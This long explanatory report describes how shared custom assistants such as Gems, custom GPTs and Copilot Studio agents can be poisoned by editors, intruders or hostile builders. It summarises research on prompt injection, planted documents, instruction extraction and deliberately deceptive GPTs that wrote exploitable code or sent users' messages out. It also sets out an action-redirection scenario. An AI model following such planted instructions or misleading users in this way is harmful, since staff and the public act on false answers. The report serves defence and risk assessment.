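# Shared custom AI assistants and the poisoning of other users' answers

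## How a change to a shared assistant reaches its users

A shared assistant is a chatbot or agent that one person sets up and other people use. Companies build them for narrow jobs such as explaining the leave policy or answering questions about expenses. Google offers them as Gems in its Gemini app, OpenAI as custom GPTs and workspace agents in ChatGPT, and Microsoft as agents that customers make in Copilot Studio. The person who creates an assistant is its builder, or "maker" in Microsoft's terminology, and anyone else with permission to change it is an editor.

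Most users of a shared assistant have no right to edit it. They depend on text that somebody else wrote, and anyone who can change that text can change the answers they all read. Poisoning means deliberately altering what an assistant relies on so that its later answers or actions serve the person who made the change.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date and February 11, 2027 for some workspaces, and directs creators to plugins. Plugins also combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

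### The parts of an assistant

Instructions are the text that the model receives before each user's question. They set the assistant's task, tone and limits, and according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, they apply to every conversation.

Knowledge files are documents that the builder or an editor uploads for the assistant to consult. A custom GPT can have up to 20 and a Copilot Studio agent up to 500. OpenAI advises builders to put rules in the instructions and keep the files for reference material, but the model does not enforce this division.

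A connected source is a live store, such as a SharePoint site or a Drive folder, that the assistant reads when it answers. The source's content can change without anyone opening the assistant's settings.

Tools are functions the assistant uses to query or act on another system, for example to look up an order or file a ticket. In custom GPTs they are called "actions". Some tools and sources run on a shared connection, which is logged in as the builder or a service account rather than as the person asking. Shared connections matter most in Copilot Studio.

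### One question from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a Copilot Studio agent where to return an unspent travel advance. The agent answers by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Microsoft's *Enhance AI responses by using Retrieval Augmented Generation* divides this process into four steps.

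1. The system rewrites the question to make it easier to search for, using up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as context.
2. It runs the rewritten question against every knowledge source the builder has set up, and takes the top three results from each.
3. The model composes an answer from those results, following the builder's custom instructions, and adds citations.
4. Automated checks screen the answer for harmful content and test whether it rests on the retrieved text.

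The search in step 2 can find a document even when the employee's question uses different words. Older OpenAI help text, which a forum user quotes in *File Search pricing (retreive the docs info)*, says that the system for custom GPTs cut each file into chunks, stored a mathematical representation of each one, and retrieved the chunks closest to a question. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* adds that this kind of search finds similar passages even when they share few or no keywords with the question.

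This helps anyone who wants to alter an answer. A passage about repaying advances will come up for both "where do I return the money?" and "advance repayment account", so the editor doesn't have to guess how colleagues will phrase their questions. Changing only the account number doesn't change the passage's subject, so the passage should rank about where it did before.

The checks in step 4 offer little protection here. A check that an answer matches its sources will pass a false account number if the model copied it accurately from a false file. Unless another source has the right number, the system has nothing to compare it with.

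### Why one change reaches everyone, and why few people see it

A shared assistant uses the same instructions and files for all its users. In a custom GPT, an editor's changes stay in a draft until the editor publishes them by selecting "Update", which makes them live for all users at once.

Poisoning a single person's assistant works differently. Many chatbots remember what each user has told them, and Microsoft's security researchers found companies trying to plant favourable remarks about themselves in that memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Over 60 days, the researchers counted 50 such attempts from 31 companies. For an attempt to work, each victim has to click a button. According to OpenAI, custom GPTs have no saved memory and every conversation starts fresh. This keeps one user's chat from affecting the next user's, but a poisoned file or instruction is part of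 the GPT's configuration, so it is present in every new conversation.

A change to the assistant's instructions reaches more conversations than a change to its files, because the instructions are present in every conversation, while a passage in a file has an effect only when the assistant retrieves it to answer a question.

Users see the finished answer, normally the model's paraphrase of several passages, but not the instructions behind it. In Copilot Studio, citations to uploaded files don't link to the file by default, though a builder can add a link. Microsoft also documents a way for Copilot Studio agents to return exact excerpts instead of a summary. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a feature that searches a company's connected apps and lists the sources behind an answer, with the snippets it used and a link to each original.

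Such links help users catch a model that has garbled its source, but they help much less when the source itself is false. An employee who clicks through finds altered text that matches the answer, and would see a problem only if they already knew the right account number or had kept an older copy. Microsoft's researchers also observe that users do not always check an assistant's recommendations the way they might check an unfamiliar website.

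Builders also have trouble noticing a change, because they cannot read other people's conversations with a custom GPT. An honest builder whose file someone else has altered will probably learn of it from a complaint.

### Who could make the change

Poisoning a shared assistant is easiest for a dishonest editor, because the company has already given this person the right to change it. The editor doesn't need to break any security, and replacing one line in a file looks like ordinary maintenance.

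An outsider who takes over an editor's account can make the same changes as the editor, and the change history will attribute them to an employee who did nothing. Choosing editors carefully doesn't protect against a stolen password, so the defence has to depend on how editors log in and whether a second person reviews their changes.

Someone who can write to a connected source may not have access to the assistant or even know that it exists. They can write a false statement into a document and wait for the assistant to repeat it. They can also use prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as material to process but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling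 the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction.

A language model receives the builder's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C argues that because the model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit the damage it can do. Filters that look for hidden commands are imperfect for this reason. They do not help against a false statement, such as a wrong account number, because it contains no command.

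*ConfusedPilot* (2024) applied both ideas inside a company network. The researchers planted documents that led Microsoft's Copilot to give wrong responses to colleagues. Some of the documents contained text saying they took precedence over all others, and Copilot then left legitimate documents out of its answers, even though the attacker had no permission to read or change the victim's other files. The success rate of such planting varies with the system and the test.

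An assistant published by a stranger poses a different problem, because the builder can be the attacker and doesn't need to tamper with someone else's assistant. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a custom GPT that offers to correct a user's tax form, fixes the grammar and quietly changes the social security number. OpenAI may run automatic checks before a builder can share a GPT widely or list it in the GPT Store, its public catalogue. But the builder can still edit the GPT after publication, so passing those checks is weak evidence that it is safe a month later.

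It is less clear whether an ordinary user with no editing rights can alter a shared assistant just by chatting with it. Tao and colleagues describe such a case, which they call "shared content tainting". A custom GPT calculates tax with a small program stored among its files. A malicious user gets the GPT to rewrite the program so that it subtracts 10,000 from each result, and later users receive the wrong figure. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, instead treat existing knowledge files as something users cannot modify. A finding by Tao and colleagues gives some support to this view, because the identifier of the virtual machine running the code changed from one conversation to the next. If each conversation gets its own machine, a file altered there would probably not reach anyone else. Wu, Wu and Zheng's view therefore seems safer to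 accept for custom GPTs, and the concern is people who can change the stored original.

An honest editor who makes a mistake also belongs on the list, because users get the same wrong answers. The clearest public cases come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok is a public product rather than an in-house assistant, but it also runs on standing instructions that a few people can edit. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone before making it. Users spotted the line because xAI let them read the instructions, and the company removed it.

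Three months later Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change that had bypassed its review process for prompt edits. Newsday reported that the company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. Both changes produced conspicuous answers for a large audience, so they were easier to notice than a wrong digit in an account number shown to a few users.

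### An invented example

The following company and all its figures are invented. An expenses assistant serves 400 staff. One of its knowledge files gives the bank account to which staff return unspent travel advances, and an editor replaces the account number with another. Each person asks one question a month that calls for this number. The search retrieves the altered passage 80% of the time, and in 90% of those cases the model repeats the false number:

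400 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 288 wrong answers a month

If the questions arrive evenly over thirty days, the assistant gets 9.6 a day and will have given 96 wrong answers by the time somebody finds the change on the tenth day. The total is the same whether the editor is a thief or mistyped a digit. Not every wrong answer leads to a lost payment, since some staff will ask and never pay.

| Invented situation | Wrong answers |
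|---|---|
| The change stays in place for a month | 288 |
| Someone finds it after ten days | 96 |
| Someone finds it after one day | about 10 |
| Only 100 staff have the assistant, for a month | 72 |
| The false number is in the instructions, for a month | 360 |

The last row assumes that the model repeats the number at the same 90% rate. It is higher because instructions need no retrieval.

A defender has little control over how often people ask. Lowering the 80% or the 90% would make the assistant worse, because before the edit those figures measured how often staff got the right number. It is better to remove the account number from the file and have the assistant point to a page that only the finance department can change. If only some staff travel, the builder can also share the assistant with fewer people.

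Finding the change sooner offers the most room to reduce the number of wrong answers. If one in a hundred employees who receive the false number recognizes and reports it, the first report would come after an average of 100 wrong answers, which at 9.6 a day takes more than ten days. A clerk who compared the file with the official account number every morning would find the change within a day, and a reviewer who caught it before it went live would prevent any wrong answers. The number of people with editing rights affects how likely the change is to happen, but it is not part of this calculation.

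### Altered answers and leaked data

Security specialists would call this example a loss of integrity, because someone has changed information without authority. No confidential information leaves the company, so it is not a loss of confidentiality, in which someone sees information they should not have seen. *ConfusedPilot* treats the two as separate kinds of violation. Tao and colleagues also list tampering separately from information disclosure in their catalogue of 26 possible attacks on custom GPTs, 19 of which they validated at least in part.

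The defences also differ. When a Copilot Studio agent searches SharePoint, it returns only content that the person asking has permission to read. This protects against leaks but doesn't check who wrote the content. All 400 employees are allowed to read the expenses file, so this check would not block it, and a monitor that looks for sensitive data leaving the company would not raise an alert.

Much of the published research on custom GPTs measures leaks. With a basic request, Wu and colleagues got 80.2% of the most popular GPTs in OpenAI's store to reveal their instructions. They obtained details of the tools and knowledge files in every case they tried. They also cite a five-month study of the top 10,000 GPT apps, in which Zhang and colleagues found nearly 90% of the instructions exposed.

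The researchers' other experiments concern the misuse of tools and are easy to misread as evidence about false answers. Their tests of what they call knowledge poisoning had very high success rates, but they counted an attack as successful when the GPT produced a violent image, listed the system's root folders or summarized an erotic story. They also treated files that a user uploads in the chat as part of the GPT's knowledge, reasoning that both kinds end up in the same folder. A high score shows that a GPT will follow commands it finds in a file, but does not measure how often a colleague, in a separate conversation, would receive a wrong account number.

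A leak of a GPT's instructions can still help an attacker alter other users' answers. Tao and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts the instructions to learn how the GPT words its web searches, then builds a website that those searches will return when other people use the GPT.

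## Gemini Gems and the editing rights of Google Drive

A Gem is a saved version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, with its own instructions and often its own knowledge files. In September 2025, Google's *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025) announced that builders could share their Gems with colleagues and with people outside the company. Google suggested that a marketing lead could set up a Gem with the company's brand voice and share it with the whole department.

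The feature runs on Google Drive, the company's file storage service. A shared Gem sits in a Drive folder, and its builder shares it much as they would a document. Drive permissions therefore determine who can change a Gem. The Gem has its own permissions, and so does each Drive file attached to it.

Google is replacing Gems with a feature called skills. Gems in personal accounts became read-only on November 17, 2026 and disappear on December 17, according to *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (Siddiqui, 2026). Business accounts keep them until at least March 2027 and education accounts until June 2027.

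### What viewers and editors can do

Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* lists two roles. A viewer can use the Gem and read its instructions and files. An editor can also change the instructions and files, delete the Gem and share it with others. Google warns that an editor's changes "may change Gemini's response". For example, an editor could write a false account number into an expenses Gem, which could then give that number to other users. The editor saves a change by clicking "Update", and Google describes no step at which a second person approves it.

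Editors can share the Gem, so a builder who appoints one editor may end up with several. Google mentions no limit on the role an editor can give someone else. The builder can at least set an end date for a person's access, which is useful when a contractor needs editing rights for a month.

Viewers of a Gem can read its instructions and files, while users of a custom GPT normally see only the answers. An employee who doubts an answer can check the Gem's instructions for the account number, much as Grok's users found the line about Musk and Trump. Google tells builders not to share a Gem with anyone who shouldn't read its files.

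### Attached files have their own permissions

When a builder shares a Gem with attached files, Google asks whether to share the files too, if the builder has permission to share them. The builder then chooses whether recipients become viewers, commenters or editors of the files.

Pacific University's *Best Practices for Sharing Google Gems* explains to staff and students that a Gem cannot use its builder's private documents to answer other people's questions, so the builder has a reason to share them. Viewer access should be enough, but a builder in a hurry could choose "Editor" and let every recipient rewrite the documents.

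The following table applies Google's descriptions of the roles to a Google Doc attached from Drive.

| Right over the Gem | Right over the file | Change the instructions? | Add or remove files? | Change the file's text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Editor | No | No | Yes |
| Viewer | Viewer or commenter | No | No | No |
| Viewer | Editor | No | No | Yes |
| Editor | Viewer or commenter | Yes | Yes | No |
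| Editor | Editor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who has no permissions on the Gem, and so isn't in its list of users, may still be able to edit a document it relies on. This can easily happen when a builder attaches the travel policy from a team folder that forty people can edit. Those people can still edit the policy afterward, and Google's instructions for sharing a Gem don't tell the builder to check who they are. To find everyone who could change the Gem's answers, the builder has to check each file's sharing list as well as the Gem's.

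Restricting who can edit the file does little to restrain someone who can edit the Gem. Even with read-only access to the travel policy, they can detach it from the Gem and attach an altered copy. They would have to share the copy with colleagues for the Gem to use it, but they could avoid that step by putting the false number directly in the Gem's instructions.

### Whether an edited file reaches the Gem

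When someone edits a Google Doc or Sheet attached to a Gem, the Gem receives the change automatically. Google (2024) stated this when it first let builders attach such files, and added that they would have to re-upload other kinds of file after a change. The February 2025 version of Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* said more broadly that Gemini uses the most recent version of any file added from Drive.

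The two statements agree about Docs and Sheets but leave some doubt about a PDF or Word document stored in Drive. They would be consistent if the 2024 announcement meant only files uploaded from a computer, but Google doesn't say so. When the builder shares the Gem, Google also saves to Drive any files uploaded from a device, but it doesn't say whether the Gem would pick up a later change to the saved copy.

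Both statements also date from before Google introduced sharing, and the help page covers only changes that "you" make to the file. It is still reasonable to assume that a colleague's edit has the same effect, since a Google Doc has one current version regardless of who last changed it. A company can check this by attaching a harmless test file, having one employee change a word in it, and having another ask the Gem about it.

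Automatic updating is useful when the finance department changes an account number, because nobody has to remember to update the Gem. It also lets a dishonest colleague alter the Gem's answers without opening the Gem. Its instructions and list of files would look the same as before.

### What users are told

People who opened a shared Gem in 2025 saw a notice above the text box, which Li quotes in *Google now lets you share Gemini Gems* as "This Gem is shared. Instructions may change". The warning is fair, but it gives no date or editor's name, so users can't tell from it whether anyone has changed the Gem since their last visit. It also mentions only the instructions, although changing an attached file can alter the answers too.

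A user may also forget that a Gem belongs to somebody else. Li found shared Gems in a section called "Shared with me". According to the April 2026 version of Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*, a shared Gem instead joins the "My Gems" list once the user opens and interacts with it.

Google can email people when they first get access to a Gem, unless the person sharing it turns this off. Its sharing instructions don't mention notifying the owner or users when an editor later changes the Gem. To learn of a change, the owner would have to check the Gem's text regularly or rely on whatever records the company keeps.

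Users can also make their own copy of a shared Gem. A copy presumably keeps its instructions when someone edits the original, which would protect a user who copied the Gem before a malicious change. But anyone who copied it after that change would keep the false number even after the owner corrected the original.

### Organization-wide access and changes of owner

A builder with a work account can share a Gem with the whole organization instead of naming individuals. Anyone signed in to an account there can then open it. Google doesn't specify whether the builder can let all of them edit the Gem. The builder also has to give them all read access to the attached files. If the builder gives the whole organization editing rights over a file, any employee can change the answers the Gem gives the others, even without editing rights over the Gem.

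The owner can also transfer the Gem to another person who has access to it. This is useful when a builder leaves the company, but the new owner can then remove the old owner's access. An intruder who took over the owner's account could use a transfer to lock the real owner out while colleagues kept using the Gem. Google's instructions do not mention notifying users when the owner changes.

### What administrators can restrict

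Google turned Gem sharing on by default. In its guidance for administrators, Google describes a switch that turns sharing on or off for the whole company, a department or a chosen group, but no setting that lets employees share Gems without also letting them appoint editors. Builders choose between viewing and editing rights each time they share a Gem, so a company that wants only a few editors has to rely on its builders to select "Viewer".

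Gems that people have already shared stay accessible after an administrator turns the setting off, and people can go on sharing them from Drive. If the administrator turned it off because of a poisoned Gem, people could still use that Gem, so somebody would also have to correct it or remove their access. It is less clear what happens when someone later shares a Gem with an employee whose own setting is off. Google says the setting controls both sharing Gems and using shared ones, but explains only its effect on sharing.

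If a company's Drive settings let employees share documents with outsiders, employees can share Gems with them too. Google doesn't reserve the editor role for employees, so a supplier or former consultant with an outside account could apparently edit a shared Gem. An administrator can prevent this by restricting external sharing in Drive, but the restriction would also affect ordinary documents.

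### Evidence from attacks on Gemini

There appears to be no published attack on a shared Gem. The concern rests on Google's documented design. For editors of a Gem, this evidence is fairly strong, since Google states that they can change the responses. It is harder to judge how reliably a Gem would repeat a false statement from an attached file, or how soon its users would notice, because nobody seems to have measured either.

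The closest research concerns prompt injection against Gemini's other assistants. SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say* describes 2024 tests by the security company HiddenLayer of instructions hidden in emails and shared documents. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios that used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The consequences ranged from spam and disinformation to control of devices in the victim's home, and one class of attack altered the assistant's permanent memory.

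A shared document is similar to a file attached to a Gem, so these results make it plausible that hidden instructions could work in an attached file too. However, the results don't show how a Gem treats its files.

Google says Gemini checks documents for malicious prompts and suspicious links before using them, leaves out what it finds and tells the user that it has excluded some content. Like other filters of this kind, this check would let through a false account number with no command attached. A dishonest editor also doesn't need to hide a command in a document, because they can write it in the Gem's instructions, which Gemini is designed to follow.

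### What carries over to skills

A skill is a set of reusable instructions that a user can call up in any Gemini conversation. Google automatically converts Gems into draft skills, which, according to Siddiqui, keep the Gem's instructions, sharing permissions and supported files. A false line in a Gem's instructions would then carry over to the draft, and so would editing rights that a colleague should no longer have.

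People who receive a skill get an email and can review the skill before installing it, so a careful reader may spot a false instruction. The review offers less protection against changes to files, because files from Drive update in real time and have separate permissions. Someone with editing rights to a file can therefore alter it after the recipient's review. It is unclear whether a later change to the skill's instructions would prompt a second review.

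Skills could also make a wrong answer harder to trace. A Gem has its own conversations, whereas users can combine several skills in one chat and have Gemini trigger them automatically. An employee who received a false account number might not know which skill supplied it.

Converting a Gem to a skill can change its answers even without an attacker. Skills accept at most 100 MB of files in total, and Infobae's *La fecha en la que Google borrará los "Gems" de Gemini* (2026) reports that Google removes the largest files first when a Gem exceeds this limit. Files in old Microsoft Office formats such as .doc and .xls don't transfer either. If a company keeps its current travel policy in a .doc file and an outdated summary in a PDF, the new skill could be left with only the summary.

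Companies may have to check both Gems and skills for a while. In October 2026 Google postponed skills for business accounts, saying it wanted a "safe and reliable" rollout (Mehta, 2026, *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users*). By mid-November it had begun releasing file attachments and sharing for skills to business customers, whose Gems remain available until at least March.

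## Custom GPTs inside a company workspace

A workspace is a ChatGPT account that a company manages for its employees, with shared settings and permissions. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs in these workspaces. According to its *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, affected workspaces on the Enterprise plan lost the ability to create new ones on October 26, 2026. Standard retirement follows on December 11. Only FedRAMP workspaces and those with a deferral approved by OpenAI have until February 2027. FedRAMP workspaces, which meet the US government's security requirements for cloud services, can still create GPTs.

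OpenAI has changed its plans for custom GPTs. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reported in April 2026 that existing GPTs would stay for the time being and that OpenAI was working on a tool to convert them into workspace agents, a newer product for teams. In an earlier timetable on the blog of Pickaxe, a competitor, the creation of GPTs was to end on September 25, but it ended a month later. The retirement date has not changed so far. On December 2, Blanco (2026) still gave it as December 11 in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*.

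Anyone with editing rights can keep changing a GPT until it is retired or someone migrates it to a plugin. Migration makes the original read-only.

### Who can open a GPT and who can change it

A builder who shares a GPT makes two choices. The sharing level determines who can open it.

| Sharing level | Who can open the GPT |
|---|---|
| Invite-only | People and groups the builder names |
| Anyone at your workspace with the link | Any colleague who has the link |
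| Your workspace | Any colleague |
| Anyone with the link | Anyone who has the link, inside or outside the company |
| GPT Store | The public |

People with the "Can chat" permission can use the GPT, those with "Can view settings" can also see its configuration, and those with "Can edit" can change it. People who arrive through a public link or the GPT Store can't view or edit the settings. Bad edits are therefore mainly a risk from colleagues, or from an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account.

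OpenAI doesn't say whether a builder can give everyone in the workspace "Can edit" permission at once. In its instructions, the builder picks a sharing level and then a permission level, and the only restrictions listed are on public sharing. An administrator would do well to test whether this works.

A builder can directly invite up to 100 recipients, but a group counts as one recipient regardless of its size, so a builder could reach 6,000 colleagues by inviting 100 groups of 60 people. The limit therefore does little to restrict the number of editors. If the builder gives the finance department's group "Can edit" permission, everyone in finance can rewrite the GPT, and a new hire who joins the group presumably gets the same permission automatically.

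"Can view settings" is useful for checking a GPT. The builder of an expenses GPT could give this permission to the clerk who knows the correct bank account number, and the clerk could then read the instructions but not change them. The settings may not show the clerk the full text of the knowledge files, though. Users who can only chat may be able to get those files. *Inside the Security Gaps of Custom AI Assistants* (Token Security, 2026) reports that a GPT that can run Python code will list its files for a user who asks and let them download the files. An employee who only wants to know where to send money is unlikely to try this.

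Companies have more control over custom GPTs than over Gems. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes settings that control which roles can create or edit GPTs and how widely members can share them. An administrator can therefore limit editing to a small group of employees while everyone else can still use the GPTs, whereas Google lets each Gem's builder choose who can edit it.

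### What shared editing solved and what it exposed

At first, only the person who created a GPT could edit it. In *Workspace*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers on the Team plan for smaller companies complained that they had bought the plan to work on GPTs together and couldn't. One asked what would happen to a GPT when its builder left the company. An Enterprise customer's workaround was to pay for an additional account, make it the owner of the GPTs and share that account among the people who needed to edit them.

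The old rule limited each GPT to one editor, and so to one possible dishonest editor, but several people could get around it by logging in to the same account. A record of changes to the GPT would then have shown only that account, not which person made each change. With "Can edit", each editor uses their own login, so the company can tell their changes apart. However, a GPT with eight editors also gives an outsider eight accounts to try to steal, and any one of them can be used to change what everybody reads.

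When a company removes a GPT's owner from its workspace in the usual way, ownership passes to a workspace owner, one of the people who run the company's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI marks the GPT as unassigned. The workspace owner can then give it to someone else. Until then, the GPT presumably keeps answering questions and its other editors can still change it, although the person who knew it best has left.

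Only workspace owners can reassign a GPT, so an intruder with the builder's password could rewrite the GPT but couldn't transfer it to another account and shut the builder out. The owner of a Gem can make such a transfer.

### From draft to live answer

If an editor replaces the account number in the expenses GPT's instructions, colleagues still get the old number until the editor selects "Update". Before then, the editor can test the draft in a preview window.

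The preview is meant to help editors catch mistakes, but a dishonest editor can also use it to test a false answer without colleagues seeing the attempts. The editor can ask for the account number in ten different ways, check which replies are uncertain or leave the number out, and adjust the planted wording until the GPT gives the false number every time.

OpenAI doesn't describe any step where a second person approves an update. Before a GPT is shared more widely, automatic checks compare it with OpenAI's policies and sharing requirements, but a wrong account number doesn't violate any of them. Colleagues get an email when a builder first shares a GPT with them directly, but OpenAI doesn't mention one when an editor later changes it.

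OpenAI also doesn't say whether two editors work in the same draft. If they do, an honest editor who corrects a typo and selects "Update" could publish a colleague's false number without reading it, and the change might appear under the honest editor's name.

Once somebody complains, editors can restore an earlier version of the GPT. Builders can't read other people's chats, but OpenAI gives the company access to conversations with GPTs through its Compliance Platform, so an investigator could look for the employees who received the false number and warn them.

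### Actions that run on the builder's key

An action connects a GPT to an outside system through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The builder decides which system the action contacts and how it logs in.

Suppose the expenses GPT has an action that looks up travel advances in the finance system, and an employee asks how much they still owe. ChatGPT sends the relevant parts of the question to the finance system, along with a key that the builder stored when setting up the action. The finance system accepts the key and returns an amount, which the model puts into a sentence.

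Every employee's request uses the same key, so, as Token Security points out, everyone who uses such a GPT has the builder's access. If the builder may see all 400 employees' advances, the finance system can't use the key to identify requests from people who should see only their own. If the key also allows changes, and the action supports them, a user could alter records they have no right to edit.

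Token Security says the same about OAuth tokens, but this claim is less certain. OAuth normally lets each person grant access from their own account, so a company should check how an action logs in before assuming that everyone using it shares one identity. Apps, which OpenAI added to GPTs in October 2025, avoid the problem by having each user log in separately. A GPT can use apps or actions, but not both.

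An editor can change an action as well as the instructions and files. They could replace the finance system's address with their own server's. After the next update, that server would receive the relevant parts of each employee's request and could send back any answer, including a false account number. The number would not appear in the GPT's instructions or files, so a clerk who checked both would find nothing wrong. The server could also return correct information on most days, which would make complaints harder to reproduce.

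The editor might also obtain the stored key and use it to log in to the real finance system, if ChatGPT keeps sending the key after somebody changes the address. OpenAI's help pages on GPTs don't cover whether it does. The whole scenario is an inference from how actions work rather than a documented incident.

Users would be unlikely to notice. Depending on the GPT and the type of action, ChatGPT may ask for approval before it sends a request, but someone who approves the same lookup every week has little reason to check where the request goes.

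Workspace owners can prevent the simplest version of this attack, in which an editor points an action at their own server. Owners can list the domains that actions in the company's GPTs may contact, and ChatGPT may reject an action that points anywhere else. If they list none, OpenAI allows no actions at all.

How well the list protects users depends on which domains are on it. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. This is safe if the company controls them, but much less safe if the domain belongs to a hosting service that rents subdomains to anyone, because the editor could rent one. The list applies to the whole workspace and can't vary by role, so a domain added for the marketing team is also available to the editors of the expenses GPT. Even if the list contained only the company's own domain, an editor could still point the action at a test copy of the finance system that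 has last year's account number in it.

### What moves to a plugin

The plugins that OpenAI recommends as replacements work inside ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than as separate chatbots. According to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026), migration turns a GPT's instructions into a skill, but builders often have to recreate its actions through connectors that OpenAI supports or through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

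Migration takes the latest published version of the GPT and leaves drafts behind. OpenAI doesn't discuss what this means for a GPT that someone has tampered with, but it seems to follow that an unnoticed bad edit will move to the plugin. If an editor published a false account number in November, the plugin would still contain it in December, and a colleague's unpublished correction would be lost.

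A rebuilt action is less likely to keep a false address, because somebody has to set up the connection again. They could still copy the address from the old GPT without checking it.

After migration, the old GPT keeps working until its retirement date, but nobody can edit it. If the finance department discovers the false number a day later, the builder can correct the plugin but apparently not the GPT, which would keep giving colleagues the wrong account. In a workspace with a deferral, this could last until February. The builder would have to delete the old GPT or cut off access to it, if its read-only state still allows either. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* tells builders to finish essential edits before they migrate, and that work should include checking every account number, address and file.

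The GPT's creator or a workspace administrator can carry out the migration. OpenAI recommends reviewing the new plugin and testing it on the tasks that people normally gave the GPT, according to a notice summarized in enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026). This will show whether the plugin works like the original. But a tester who assumes the GPT's answers were correct will miss a false number, because the plugin will repeat it. The tester has to compare the plugin's answers with the finance department's own records.

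### Who can change a plugin, and when users get the change

Access to the GPT doesn't carry over to the plugin, so the creator has to share the plugin again. This is a nuisance for a large team, but it removes old permissions, whereas Google's conversion of Gems into skills preserves them. A former project member who could still edit the GPT in November has no rights over the plugin unless somebody grants them.

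Fewer people can edit a plugin. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, only a workspace plugin's creator and workspace owners or administrators with the necessary permissions can edit it, and sharing the plugin with a colleague doesn't let them edit it. The rule is less clear for plugins uploaded as ZIP files, where OpenAI also mentions people with "editor" permissions but doesn't explain how they get them. For most teams, the rule is close to the one that early Team customers complained about, and some may be tempted to set up a shared account again.

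A bad edit to a plugin could nevertheless reach more people than a bad edit to a GPT. Employees normally install plugins themselves, but an administrator can have ChatGPT install one automatically for the whole workspace or for everyone with a certain role. ChatGPT then uses the plugin whenever it seems relevant. An employee who asks about travel advances in an ordinary chat could receive a false number from an expenses plugin that they never chose and may not know about.

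Plugins don't entirely eliminate shared connections either. Some of their apps require each user to log in, but others need no login or use a connection the workspace administrator has set up. However, in Enterprise workspaces, ordinary members can't create plugins that use MCP servers unless an administrator turns on that permission.

Companies can also import a collection of plugins from GitHub, a site where developers store and edit code, and have ChatGPT fetch changes every day. Anyone who can edit the files there could presumably change a plugin without having any rights over it in ChatGPT, much as someone with access to a Google Doc can change a Gem.

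For other workspace plugins, OpenAI explains how to edit a plugin or upload a new version, but not when people who already have it installed get the change. Its rules for the public plugin directory suggest that the timing may depend on which part of the plugin changes. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, changes to a public plugin's MCP server go live without a new upload once they pass automated checks, but developers must submit a new ZIP file to change its skills.

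If installed plugins update automatically, a bad edit reaches everyone, as it does with a GPT, and so does the correction. If they don't, people who installed the plugin before the bad edit are safe from it, but those who installed it afterward keep the false number until they get the corrected version. Creators who share a plugin as a ZIP file should expect it not to update automatically, because they may be unable to correct the copies that colleagues have uploaded.

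## Assistants built by strangers in the GPT Store and on public links

A stranger who builds a GPT for the public already has the editing rights that a colleague would need to poison a workspace GPT, and only has to get people to use it. From January 2024, the builder could reach the public through the GPT Store or by sharing a link.

According to OpenAI, free and paid personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. Owners can still edit existing GPTs if their plan and permissions allow it, so a stranger who published one in 2024 may still be able to change it until OpenAI retires it. The research on the GPT Store is becoming dated, but a stranger can use the same approach with any assistant that people open from a public link, as a 2025 demonstration with Copilot Studio showed.

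Shortly before the store opened, Tao and colleagues sorted attacks involving custom GPTs by whether the GPT, the user, or both are hostile. A hostile GPT can deceive an honest user, as in their example of the altered tax form. A hostile user can attack an honest GPT, for instance to extract its instructions. If both are hostile, the GPT gives the user illicit material, such as malware. A stranger who poisons answers is running a hostile GPT against honest users, but most of the large studies tested what hostile users could do.

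### Seven GPTs built to deceive

In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (January 2024), Antebi, Azulay and colleagues showed what a hostile builder could do by making seven GPTs that posed as helpful experts and chatting with them as a user would.

Five of the GPTs offered help with programming. The Java assistant told the user to install an old version with a known security hole, then added code that exploited it. The PHP and C assistants wrote code that worked but was open to common attacks. A Python assistant supplied a login script with lines that would delete the Windows folder. Another GPT, which converted Python code into a different format, replaced a popular software library with one whose name differed by a single letter.

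The other two tried to steal information. One claimed to offer psychological help and told the user that the conversation was private, while an action sent the user's messages to an outside server. The other offered IT support and gave the user a link to a fake login page for Discord, a chat service.

The programming examples resemble the false account number in the expenses assistant. The user gets a plausible answer to their question, with a harmful detail they may not know enough to spot. The psychology GPT was easier to catch because ChatGPT asked for permission before sending the data. Antebi and colleagues expected few people to open the request and read its contents, but they did not test this on users. They showed that a builder could make such GPTs, but did not measure how many people would fall for them.

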